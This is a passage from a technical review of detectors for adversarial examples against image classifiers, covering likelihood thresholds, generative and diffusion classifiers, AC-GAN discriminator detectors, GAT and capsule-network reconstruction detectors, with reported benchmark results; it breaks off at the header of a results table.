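On CIFAR-10, the informed boundary attack always succeeded, although the threshold was strict enough to flag 21.4% of clean test images. On MNIST, the threshold flagged no clean test images and the same attack always failed. The MNIST detector is less safe than this suggests, because an attacker who knows about it can still use the simpler version of the boundary attack, which got past it in at least 36% of cases. The CIFAR-10 detector would have seemed to work well if it had been tested only with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

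Blends of two clean images help explain the difference. The informed boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and must move to the original without being flagged on the way. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and only 0.5% of pairs had a path on which the detector flagged nothing. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the photographs themselves, and the detector flagged none of them. Blending usually lowers contrast, which may be part of the reason.

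MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so the researchers built a dataset with MNIST's labels and CIFAR-10's complexity. They replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. A flow still classified 98% of these images correctly, but its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and blends were again more likely than real images. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, so the failure must come from the added detail, which is unrelated to the label. This fits the arithmetic above, because a varied background widens the spread between images without increasing the log-likelihood penalty for a wrong label.

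### Generative classifiers that resist attacks on digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had more success on MNIST. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, they trained a separate variational autoencoder on each digit. To classify an image, their system searches each autoencoder for the code that best explains it, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes, and compares the resulting likelihoods. It labelled 99% of clean digits correctly. Against every $L_2$ attack they tried, with changes of up to 1.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it kept 80% accuracy, compared with 35% for an adversarially trained network and 8% for an ordinary one. Many of the images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people. When the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.3, its accuracy fell to 8%, although a variant that first turned each pixel black or white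 kept 77%.

The likelihood in this system depends mainly on the Euclidean distance between the image and its reconstruction. A small change to the image can change that distance only a little, so Schott and colleagues could derive a minimum size for a successful attack on each digit. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, and in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 the system reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

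Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they tested detection on the simpler task of telling aeroplanes from frogs. They set the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate and assumed the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. On MNIST, the likelihood detectors caught attacks that changed pixel values by 0.3 or more, a plainly visible change. On aeroplanes and frogs, they missed attacks with changes of 0.1, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Detection improved when the generative model used features from an ordinary classifier instead of pixels. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the immunity to attacks reported on simple images did not carry over to ImageNet, though they list detecting attacks among their model's strengths.

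### Comparing labels instead of likelihoods of different images

Later generative classifiers removed some of the obstacles that Fetaya and colleagues had identified. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, used a relative of diffusion models that can compute likelihoods. It labelled 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 3.11 bits per dimension, so high accuracy does not have to come at the expense of the likelihood. Blends of two photographs were also less likely than the photographs themselves, as they should be. Yet projected gradient descent fooled it on all 216 images tested, at the usual limit of 8 steps per pixel value. High likelihoods for blended images therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. (This was a test of the labels alone, without a detector.)

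Diffusion classifiers have done better. They add noise to an image, have a class-conditional diffusion model predict the noise under each label, and choose the label with the lowest average error. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, found that the error varies so much with the random noise that even thousands of separate samples per label are too few to distinguish classes reliably. But when they used the same noise for every label, the differences between labels were much more consistent. Comparing labels also cancels the effect of anything that raises the error under all of them, such as a detailed background, which a threshold on $p(x \mid \hat{c})$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted label, does not do. The AC-GAN avoids comparing likelihoods because it has a separate output for the class.

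In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked a plain diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 35.9% at the 8-step limit. They then slightly adjusted each image to make it more likely before classifying it. This raised accuracy under attack to 75.7%, about as high as the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 89.9%. They also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would resist every attack they tried. This is weak evidence about real models, because the ideal model already contains the test images with their correct labels.

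These classifiers resist attacks better than the one Zimmermann and colleagues built, even though all of them rely on closely related models. The most likely reason is that the more resistant ones average over added noise, which smooths out the effect of small changes to the image. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that this averaging limits how fast the scores can change. With further smoothing, they certified the correct label of 70.7% of CIFAR-10 test images against any change with an $L_2$ size below 0.5, though certifying one image took up to a billion runs of the network. This guarantee comes from the smoothing and not from a close fit to the data, so it does not conflict with the counterexample.

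A detector could use this robustness by running a diffusion classifier alongside the main classifier and flagging every image on which they disagree. Based on the 2023 figures, it would catch at least 76% of successful attacks of the kinds tested. If the main classifier were almost always right on clean images, the detector would falsely flag about 10% of them, because the diffusion classifier mislabels that many. This detector would be far better than the likelihood threshold that flagged 21.4% of clean images and missed every informed boundary attack, but its false-alarm rate would still be too high for most uses.

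Recent work has mostly improved the accuracy and speed of generative classifiers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they cope better than discriminative ones with distribution shift, which is a different problem from deliberate attacks. They still need a lot of computation because, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out, the amount grows in proportion to the number of classes. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that a diffusion classifier has to run its model several times for each class. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) replaces diffusion with autoregressive models that can predict the parts of an image in any order. With predictions averaged over several orders, these models were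 more accurate than diffusion classifiers and up to 25 times more efficient. Discriminative models still lead in robustness, however. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all rely on adversarial training.

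## Detectors built from class-conditional GANs

A GAN does not provide a likelihood, so a detector built on one avoids the large likelihood differences that hide a wrong label in a density model. Researchers first used the discriminator's output and the generator's reconstruction error to look for signs of disease in medical scans.

### AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN, the first GAN-based anomaly detector. They trained a GAN on a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from retinal scans of healthy people. To test a new patch $x$, AnoGAN starts from a random vector $z$ and adjusts it in 500 gradient steps until the generated patch $G(z)$ resembles $x$ as closely as possible. It then computes an anomaly score from what remains:

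$$A(x) = 0.9 \sum |x - G(z)| + 0.1 \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|,$$

where $f$ is the output of an inner layer of the discriminator. The first sum compares pixel values. The second compares features that the discriminator learned while telling real patches from generated ones. Since the generator has only learned to produce healthy tissue, it should reproduce a diseased patch badly.

The test patches came from ten healthy people and ten patients with fluid in the retina. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the discriminator's output alone. At the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, AnoGAN detected 73% of the patches with fluid and falsely flagged 11% of the others.

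Running 500 gradient steps for every patch is slow. The successor, f-AnoGAN, adds an encoder $E$, a network that maps an image to a suitable $z$ in a single step. *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, gives the loss that the encoder minimises on normal images:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - G(E(x))\rVert^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\lVert f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\rVert^2\right]$$

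Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ the number of discriminator features and $\kappa$ a weight. The encoder made real-time detection feasible, according to Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026). They also conclude that anomaly detectors for retinal scans work best on abnormalities with clear outlines and strong contrast, and that subtle ones remain difficult. Their review, *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, shares three authors with the AnoGAN paper.

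### Why small changes escape an ordinary GAN

Adversarial changes are subtler than fluid in a retina. Let $e = x - G(z)$ be what remains after the generator has done its best with a clean image, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's change. With the same $z$, the squared reconstruction error of the altered image is

$$\lVert e + \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 + 2\,e\cdot\delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

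An attacker who ignores the detector chooses $\delta$ independently of $e$, so the middle term should be close to zero on average. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 gives a $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ of at most 3.0. Wang and colleagues found that Defense-GAN, a defence that uses an ordinary GAN, reconstructed attacked CIFAR-10 images with an error of about 0.01 per pixel value, or 31 for the whole image. The attack therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the error, which is probably much less than the normal variation in error between clean images. Searching for a new $z$ can only reduce the error.

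Another weakness is that the discriminator isn't trained to respond to the faint pattern that an adversarial example adds to a real photograph. It learns to tell real photographs from the generator's imitations, so it becomes sensitive to the generator's typical mistakes.

Checking the image against its predicted label can avoid both problems. *MixDefense* (2021) argues that the smaller the adversarial change, the more obvious the contradiction between image and label, because the image still plainly shows its original class.

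### Training an AC-GAN

In an AC-GAN, the generator receives a class label $c$ as well as a random vector $z$, and produces an image $G(z|c)$ of that class. Besides $D(x)$, the discriminator outputs $p_D(c|x)$, the probability that an image belongs to class $c$. Training uses two quantities, the source loss and the class loss:

$$L_{\text{source}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c'}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z|c'))\big)\big]$$

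$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_D(c|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c'}\big[\log p_D(c'|G(z|c'))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the true label of a real image, and $c'$ is the label of a generated image, drawn uniformly at random from the classes. Although they are called losses, both quantities are average log-probabilities of correct answers, so they are high when the discriminator does well.

The discriminator maximises $L_{\text{source}} + L_{\text{class}}$, and the generator minimises $L_{\text{source}} - L_{\text{class}}$. Their objectives therefore conflict over whether a generated image looks real, but both improve when the discriminator assigns that image to the class the generator was given.

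Because of this cooperation, the generator can lower the class loss by producing images that are very easy to classify, and Wang and colleagues note that AC-GANs tend to generate only such images. AC-GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, where the images of a class all look much the same, and the risk grows with the number of classes. These problems matter a great deal for a detector that reconstructs its inputs, because the generator must also be able to reproduce unusual clean images. A detector that uses only the discriminator depends less on the quality of the generated images.

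### Three statistics and three detectors

Given an image $x$ and the label $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicts for it, Wang and colleagues compute three detection statistics from the trained AC-GAN:

$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat{c}|x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \lVert x - G(z|\hat{c}) \rVert^2$$

$S_R$ measures whether the image looks real, and $S_C$ measures whether the discriminator's output is consistent with the predicted label. $S_g$ is the class-conditional reconstruction error, the distance from the image to the closest one the generator can produce for that label.

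Their main detector, D-AD (discriminator-based anomaly detection), combines the two discriminator outputs as if they were independent,

$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c}|x),$$

and flags the image if $S_d$ is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −2, so that the detector flags an image when the product of the two probabilities is below about 0.135. The probabilities in this example are invented.

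| Image | Predicted label | $D(x)$ | $p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$ | $S_d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | cat | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.41 | Passed |
| The same photograph after an attack | dog | 0.60 | 0.05 | −3.51 | Flagged |
| Clean photograph of a half-hidden dog | dog | 0.30 | 0.35 | −2.25 | Flagged (false alarm) |

The attack hardly changes how real the cat looks, so $D(x)$ alone would not have exposed it. Nearly all of the drop in $S_d$ comes from the label, because the discriminator still classifies the image as a cat. The half-hidden dog has the right label, but the discriminator has low confidence both that the image is real and that it shows a dog, and the combination is enough to trigger a false alarm.

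G-AD (generator-based anomaly detection) uses only $S_g$ and flags images with a high reconstruction error. All-AD fits a multivariate Gaussian to all three statistics and flags images whose combination of values is too improbable under it. The Gaussian is only a rough fit because $S_R$ and $S_C$ are probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

### Results against attackers who do not know the detector

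Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They attacked a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which correctly labelled 99.4% of the test images in MNIST, 92.8% in CIFAR-10 and 61.4% in Tiny-ImageNet. They counted only correctly labelled test images as clean, so the Tiny-ImageNet test left out more than a third of the photographs.

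The attacks were grey-box and targeted, each aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. FGSM changed each pixel value by 0.05 (0.2 on MNIST) on a scale from 0 to 1. The low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack stopped once the wrong label narrowly outscored all others, while the high-confidence version continued until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 90%.

They measured performance by pAUC-0.2, the area under the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates below 20%. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A perfect detector scores 0.2. A detector that flags images at random has equal detection and false-alarm rates, so the area is a triangle and the score is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Dividing a score by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range, though not the rate at any particular threshold.

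The table compares the AC-GAN detectors with f-AnoGAN, three detectors that model the classifier's features (ADA, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density), and SID, a supervised detector trained on one kind of attack and tested on the other.

| Detector | MNIST, high-confidence | CIFAR-10, high-confidence | CIFAR-10, low-confidence | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet, high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
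| D-AD | 0.1915 | 0.1881 | 0.1899 | 0.1819 | 0.1532 |
| All-AD | 0.1923 | 0.1798 | 0.1825 | 0.1618 | – |
| ADA | 0.1715 | 0.1593 | 0.1601 | 0.1782 | 0.1312 |
| SID | 0.1576 | 0.1489 | 0.1412 | 0.1388 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 0.1861 | 0.1042 | 0.1125 | 0.1783 | 0.0918 |
| Kernel density | 0.1892 | 0.0533 | 0.0584 | 0.1642 | 0.0542 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.0981 | 0.0576 | 0.0563 | 0.0566 | 0.0571 |
| G-AD | 0.1525 | 0.0181 | 0.0254 | 0.0203 | – |

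Against high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, D-AD's average detection rate was 94%, compared with 80% for ADA and 29% for f-AnoGAN. On Tiny-ImageNet, D-AD's rate fell to 77%, still above ADA's 66%. Its advantage was much smaller on MNIST, where Mahalanobis distance (0.1901) and kernel density (0.1880) scored slightly higher than D-AD (0.1862) against FGSM.

On CIFAR-10, detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and kernel density did well against FGSM but poorly against Carlini-Wagner. Both rely on features from late layers, which an attack can push towards the wrong class, whereas the discriminator uses the pixels, which still show the original class.

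G-AD's score of 0.0181 on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing. The generator reproduces clean CIFAR-10 images so badly that the reconstruction error is high for almost all of them, whether or not the label is right. A class such as "dog" covers many breeds, poses and backgrounds, and the generator has learned too few of them. The score probably depends more on how hard a photograph is to reproduce than on whether someone has altered it. G-AD reached 0.1525 on MNIST, where handwritten digits of one class look much more alike. Combining the generator's statistic with the discriminator's barely helped on MNIST and made detection worse on CIFAR-10, so D-AD does better than All-AD there.

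These results do not show how much the GAN itself contributes. The output $p_D(c|x)$ is in effect a second classifier trained on the same photographs as the first, and D-AD largely checks whether the two agree. The attacks targeted only the first classifier, so they might have failed against almost any other network. Wang and colleagues do not report separate scores for $S_R$ and $S_C$, or compare D-AD with a detector that uses a second ordinary classifier. Their results are therefore good evidence for checking the label against the image, but weaker evidence that this requires a GAN.

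### Layers, speed and corrected labels

An AC-GAN can also model the features from one of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Wang and colleagues tried this with the first convolutional layer. The score fell slightly, from 0.1881 to 0.1805, against high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10.

For deeper layers, they give two-dimensional projections instead of scores, showing the features of clean cats, clean dogs and cats altered to pass as dogs. In the first layer, the altered cats were still among the clean cats. By the eleventh convolutional layer they were between the two groups, and just before the output some were very close to clean dogs. A two-dimensional projection discards most of the information, so it can't show that detection is impossible in the deeper layers. But the pattern agrees with what Miller and colleagues found with ADA, which usually detected attacks from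 earlier layers.

Using only the discriminator is also far faster. On one graphics card, D-AD took 0.002 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, because it needs only one pass through the network. The generator-based detector, G-AD, took 12.9 seconds, because it has to search for the best $z$ by gradient descent. Checking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take D-AD about 20 seconds and G-AD about 36 hours. Training the AC-GAN took about an hour and a half for CIFAR-10 and 15 hours for Tiny-ImageNet.

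After flagging an image, the system can offer a different label instead of withholding an answer. Wang and colleagues chose the discriminator's most probable class, excluding the classifier's predicted label. On CIFAR-10, this gave the correct class for 84% of the detected high-confidence attacks and 83% of the detected low-confidence ones. Both figures cover only attacks that D-AD caught, and it is most likely to catch those where the discriminator rejects the wrong label, so the proportion for all attacks could be lower.

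When a clean image is falsely flagged and the classifier had labeled it correctly, leaving out the predicted label guarantees that the corrected label is wrong. Keeping the predicted label among the options gives these images a chance of keeping their correct label, and it reduces the success rate of correction on detected attacks only slightly, to 83% and 82%. Keeping it would usually be the better choice in a system that receives many more clean images than attacks.

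The researchers also tried pix2pix, a generative model that receives the image itself as input instead of a random vector. Its reconstructions of attacked CIFAR-10 images had about a tenth of Defense-GAN's squared error. The classifier labelled 86% to 88% of these reconstructions correctly, again leaving out the original prediction. The poor results on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to come from the particular generators used, and a better one might make reconstruction useful.

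### When the attacker knows the detector

Wang and colleagues also tested D-AD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a white-box attacker. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 14%, as Miller and colleagues had done with ADA. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and the detector did not flag the image.

A grey-box attacker almost never defeated both the classifier and the detector, whatever the size of the change to the image, but a white-box attacker with no limit on that size always did. Between these extremes, the detector made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Defeating both took a larger change than defeating the classifier alone, and more optimisation steps for a change of the same size.

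Attacks that allow unlimited changes are not a fair test on their own, because an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and "dog" would then be the right label. A fair test must also consider whether the change needed to defeat the system is too small for people to notice. D-AD makes the required change larger, but its training does not guarantee that the change will be large enough to notice.

The high false-alarm rate also makes the test easier for the defender. At 14%, the detector rejects about one clean image in seven, and a threshold that rejected fewer would let more attacks through. The extra computation an attack requires doesn't offer much protection either. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack takes hundreds of steps while detection takes a single pass, but several hundred passes through a network this fast probably take only seconds, and an attacker can prepare an image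 in advance.

### GAT and detectors trained on attacks

The AC-GAN's discriminator is trained without adversarial examples, whereas *GAT* (generative adversarial training; Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2020) includes them from the start. For a problem with $K$ classes, it trains $K$ detectors, one per class. The detector for "dog" learns to distinguish clean images of dogs from images of other classes that an attack has altered to pass as dogs.

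Each detector $h_i$ gives an image a score, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, training aims to

$$\text{raise } \sigma(h_y(x)) \quad \text{and lower} \quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \sigma(h_i(x+\delta)) \ \text{ for every other class } i.$$

Because of the maximum, each detector has to reject the most convincing alteration the attack can find within the size limit $\epsilon$. Despite its name, GAT has no generator network. The attack takes the generator's place, starting from a real image of another class instead of a random vector. Fetaya and colleagues found that training density models gives almost no incentive to penalise wrong labels heavily. GAT avoids this weakness because pairing images with wrong labels is a central part of its training.

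GAT comes in two versions. The integrated version uses an ordinary classifier to predict a label $\hat{c}$ and rejects the image if the detector for that class gives it too low a score. The generative version uses no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues base the generative version on reading each detector as an unnormalised density model of its class. In the usual form of such a model,

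$$p(x \mid i) = \frac{\exp(h_i(x))}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \int \exp(h_i(x))\,dx.$$

The constant $Z_i$ makes the total probability equal to 1, but computing it would mean summing $\exp(h_i(x))$ over all possible images. A detector doesn't need it to rank images within a single class, since every score in that class has the same constant. Across classes, however, the highest score gives the most probable class only if the classes are equally common and have equal constants, and the training rule above doesn't guarantee this.

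The GAT paper claims that the method withstands white-box attacks of limited size. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested it along with twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They had expected GAT to hold up because it was simple and its original evaluation was mostly sound. But they found that the attack in that evaluation optimised an objective that did not quite correspond to defeating the system, and they corrected the objective.

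The new tests used CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Robust accuracy, roughly the share of images on which the attack fails, fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version. For the generative version, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Running the attack for longer and from more starting points lowered these figures by only about another percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

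GAT therefore gives some protection against an informed attacker, but much less than the original tests suggested. All thirteen defences in the study did worse than their papers had reported, although nearly all of those papers had tested their defence against attacks designed for it. D-AD's white-box results deserve similar caution, because they come from a single attack that its own developers designed.

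Another useful property of GAT's detectors is that when an attacker can change an image without limit to raise a detector's score, the result looks recognisably like the class in question. The detector has evidently learned something about what that class looks like. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the images that defeated D-AD without a size limit resembled their new labels.

### GANs in recent detectors

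*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a system whose first stage is a GAN discriminator that classifies images as clean or as one of five kinds of attack: FGSM, projected gradient descent, visible patches, geometric distortions such as rotation, and changes to properties such as texture. On Tiny-ImageNet, the discriminator caught 89.6% of adversarial examples and falsely rejected 3.8% of clean images.

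Those rates are not fairly comparable with D-AD's on the same image set, though they look better, because D-AD learned only from clean images, while the AEGIS discriminator trained on the same five kinds of attack that it later faced. As with other supervised detectors, the results do not show how it would handle a kind of attack it had not trained on. Boughdiri and colleagues call their attacker white-box but describe access only to the classifier, which Wang and colleagues would call grey-box. Boughdiri and colleagues list attacks that adapt to the defence among the remaining risks.

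AEGIS supplements the discriminator with later stages that make ten slightly altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measure how much the classifier's predictions and features change. The whole system reached an average AUROC of 0.918, ranging from 0.883 on geometric distortions to 0.961 on FGSM. The paper's account of the last stage is puzzling because it describes a network that was trained only on clean images but can tell five kinds of attack apart.

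In medical imaging, where GAN-based anomaly detection began, GANs are now one option among many. Wittmann and colleagues list them beside autoencoders, diffusion models, flows and models that link images with text. *AutoQC-Bench* describes f-AnoGAN but proposes its own diffusion model. Checking an image against its predicted label does not require a GAN either. *MixDefense* reconstructs each input under that label with a class-conditional generative model, as G-AD does, but replaces the pixel-by-pixel distance with a learned measure of whether the input and its reconstruction show the same thing.

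## Comparing an image with its reconstruction under the predicted label

G-AD did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but its basic idea is sensible. It reconstructs the image as a member of the predicted class and flags the input if the reconstruction is far from the original. Other detectors avoid G-AD's slow search by computing the reconstruction directly from features of the input.

### Rebuilding an image from one capsule

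*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) builds such a detector from a capsule network, which outputs a vector for each class instead of the single number an ordinary classifier gives. The vector's length represents the network's confidence that the class is present. Its direction holds the pose parameters, which describe the particular example, such as how far a handwritten "7" leans.

A second, smaller network turns pose parameters back into an image. During training it receives only the vector of the correct class and learns to reproduce the input from it, which forces that vector to record a lot about the image. In use, the correct class is unknown, so the detector relies on the predicted class $\hat{c}$. It sets the pose parameters of all other classes to zero, a step known as masking, and measures the distance between the input $x$ and the reconstruction $r(v_{\hat{c}})$:

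$$d(x) = \lVert x - r(v_{\hat{c}}) \rVert_2$$

If an attack has changed the prediction from "6" to "7", the reconstruction network receives only the vector for "7". It has never learned to draw a 6 from that vector, so the reconstruction usually matches the input poorly. When Frosst and colleagues altered images of a 6 and a 9 so that they were classified as "1", both reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the inputs did.

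They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images. This fixes the false-alarm rate on those images at 5% and requires no adversarial examples. The rate may be higher on clean images from another source, as with the p-values that Song and colleagues used.

### How much the predicted label helps

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared the capsule network with two convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image classifiers. The class-conditional CNN divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group, masking the others. The unconditional CNN reconstructs the image from the whole layer. All three networks had the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on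 clean images.

The undetected rate in the table is the share of all attempted attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The attacks were untargeted and were not designed to evade the detector. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and PGD is projected gradient descent.

| Images | Attack | Capsule network | Class-conditional CNN | Unconditional CNN |
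|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN | PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST shows the effect of conditioning most clearly. The two CNNs differ only in the masking, which reduced the undetected rate from 63% to 28%. Without masking, the hidden layer probably still holds enough information about the original digit to reproduce it well, even though the label has changed. The capsule design reduced the undetected rate further, to 19%. The PGD results on MNIST don't show the effect of conditioning, because all three detectors caught every attack. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change that large is hard to reproduce from any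 of these features.

Qin and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that capsule networks always did better than the CNNs. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the capsule network missed about twice as many PGD attacks as the class-conditional CNN.

Attacks were much harder to detect on the house numbers in SVHN. At least 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded undetected on all three networks, and masking made little difference. Qin and colleagues blame the pixel distance, which is a poor measure of visual similarity for colour photographs. Backgrounds probably add to the problem, since the vector for a digit also has to describe the rest of the picture. If clean images have large reconstruction errors, the 95th percentile is high, and the error of a slightly altered image can stay below it.

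### Attackers who also seek a low reconstruction error

Qin and colleagues then tested a white-box attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a low reconstruction error. On MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate rose from 0% to 34% for targeted attacks and 38% for untargeted ones. Evading the detector made it harder to fool the classifier. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label 51% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary PGD. On SVHN, however, 79% of targeted and 97.5% of untargeted attacks on the capsule network succeeded undetected, and both CNNs did even worse.

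Conditioning no longer reliably helped the CNNs when attackers took the detector into account. Against untargeted attacks on MNIST, the class-conditional CNN had an undetected rate of 88%, compared with 71% for the unconditional one. Much of its earlier advantage therefore depended on attackers ignoring the detector. Capsule networks kept some benefit from masking. On CIFAR-10, the version that used only the predicted class's capsule missed fewer informed attacks than a version that used all the capsules.

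Attackers without access to the network's parameters were far less successful. When Qin and colleagues prepared the informed attacks on a substitute network with the same architecture, 1% of targeted and 2.4% of untargeted attacks got past the capsule network on MNIST.

*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) gives a reason to doubt the capsule network's lead over the CNNs. In a capsule network, many small capsules vote on each class, and a repeated calculation called routing gives more weight to votes that agree. Gu and colleagues suspect that routing obscures the gradients that attacks follow, and that ordinary attacks therefore make the network look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, PGD left their capsule network with 17.3% accuracy, but an attack aimed at the votes reduced this to 4.8%. A version of the vote attack that also accounted for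 reconstruction error evaded the detector.

### Attacks that redraw the image

Frosst et al. and Qin et al. reply that many of the undetected images are no longer adversarial examples, because the attack has to make an image resemble its new class to evade the detector. In a random sample of house numbers that the informed attack had altered to pass as "0", many of those that fooled the capsule network look like zeros, which was rarely true of those that fooled the CNNs. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network succeeded mainly between classes that look alike, and Frosst et al. found no case where the attack passed a shoe off as trousers. The undetected rate counts images that now resemble their new class as failures, and to that extent it overstates how often the detector fails.

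This is a fair point about those images, but the 2019 paper doesn't count them. The attacks also had unusual freedom to redraw the digits, because on SVHN they could change each pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Turning one digit into another can take only a few strokes, much less than turning a truck into a cat. Even a convincing 0 may be a problem in use, because the system has recorded the wrong house number.

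Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, where they asked people to label the images. The participants often gave undetected images the attacker's target label, which did not happen with successful attacks on ordinary networks. They labelled the other undetected images differently, and those are still adversarial examples.

The 2020 detector adds two checks to the distance threshold. The first flags an image if the reconstruction under some other label is closer to the input than the reconstruction under the predicted label. Like a diffusion classifier, this check compares labels on the same image, so a detailed background matters less. The second classifies the reconstruction and flags the input if the label changes. The detector rejects an image if any of the three checks flags it, so adding checks can only increase false alarms at a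 given threshold.

### ContraNet and a learned measure of similarity

*DARCCC* predicted that pixel distance would work poorly on photographs, and ContraNet later replaced it with a learned measure. ContraNet first appeared as one layer of *MixDefense*, where it handles small alterations while another layer catches large ones by detecting noise. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) developed it into a standalone detector in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*.

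ContraNet's encoder $E$ summarises features such as the colours and textures of the input, and its generator $G$ combines this summary with the predicted label:

$$x' = G(E(x), \hat{c})$$

The label affects every layer of the generator, so it strongly influences what the reconstruction shows. If the input is a stop sign and the label is "stop", $x'$ closely resembles the input. If an attack has changed the label to "speed limit", $x'$ shows a speed-limit sign.

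In *MixDefense*, a network $M$ learns to compare the two images from sets of three: a clean image $x$, its reconstruction $x^+$ under the correct label, and its reconstruction $x^-$ under a wrong one. Training minimises

$$\max\big\{d(M(x), M(x^+)) - d(M(x), M(x^-)) + m,\; 0\big\},$$

where $d$ is an ordinary distance between the features that $M$ outputs. The loss reaches zero once the wrong reconstruction is farther from the image than the correct one by at least the margin $m$. A slightly blurred reconstruction of the right sign can then count as closer than a sharp picture of the wrong sign.

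The 2022 version instead uses a small classifier trained to detect whether the image and its reconstruction match. It adds a pixel-level similarity score and a discriminator that checks whether the reconstruction looks realistic, and it flags the input if any of the three rejects it. Yang and colleagues included PGD attacks when training the learned measure, so this version is partly supervised.

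The table shows its detection rates at two false-alarm rates, again for attackers who did not know about the detector. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. BIM, the basic iterative method, is closely related to PGD, and EAD tends to keep the total change across all pixel values small.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% false alarms | CIFAR-10, 3% false alarms | GTSRB, 5% false alarms | GTSRB, 3% false alarms |
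|---|---|---|---|---|
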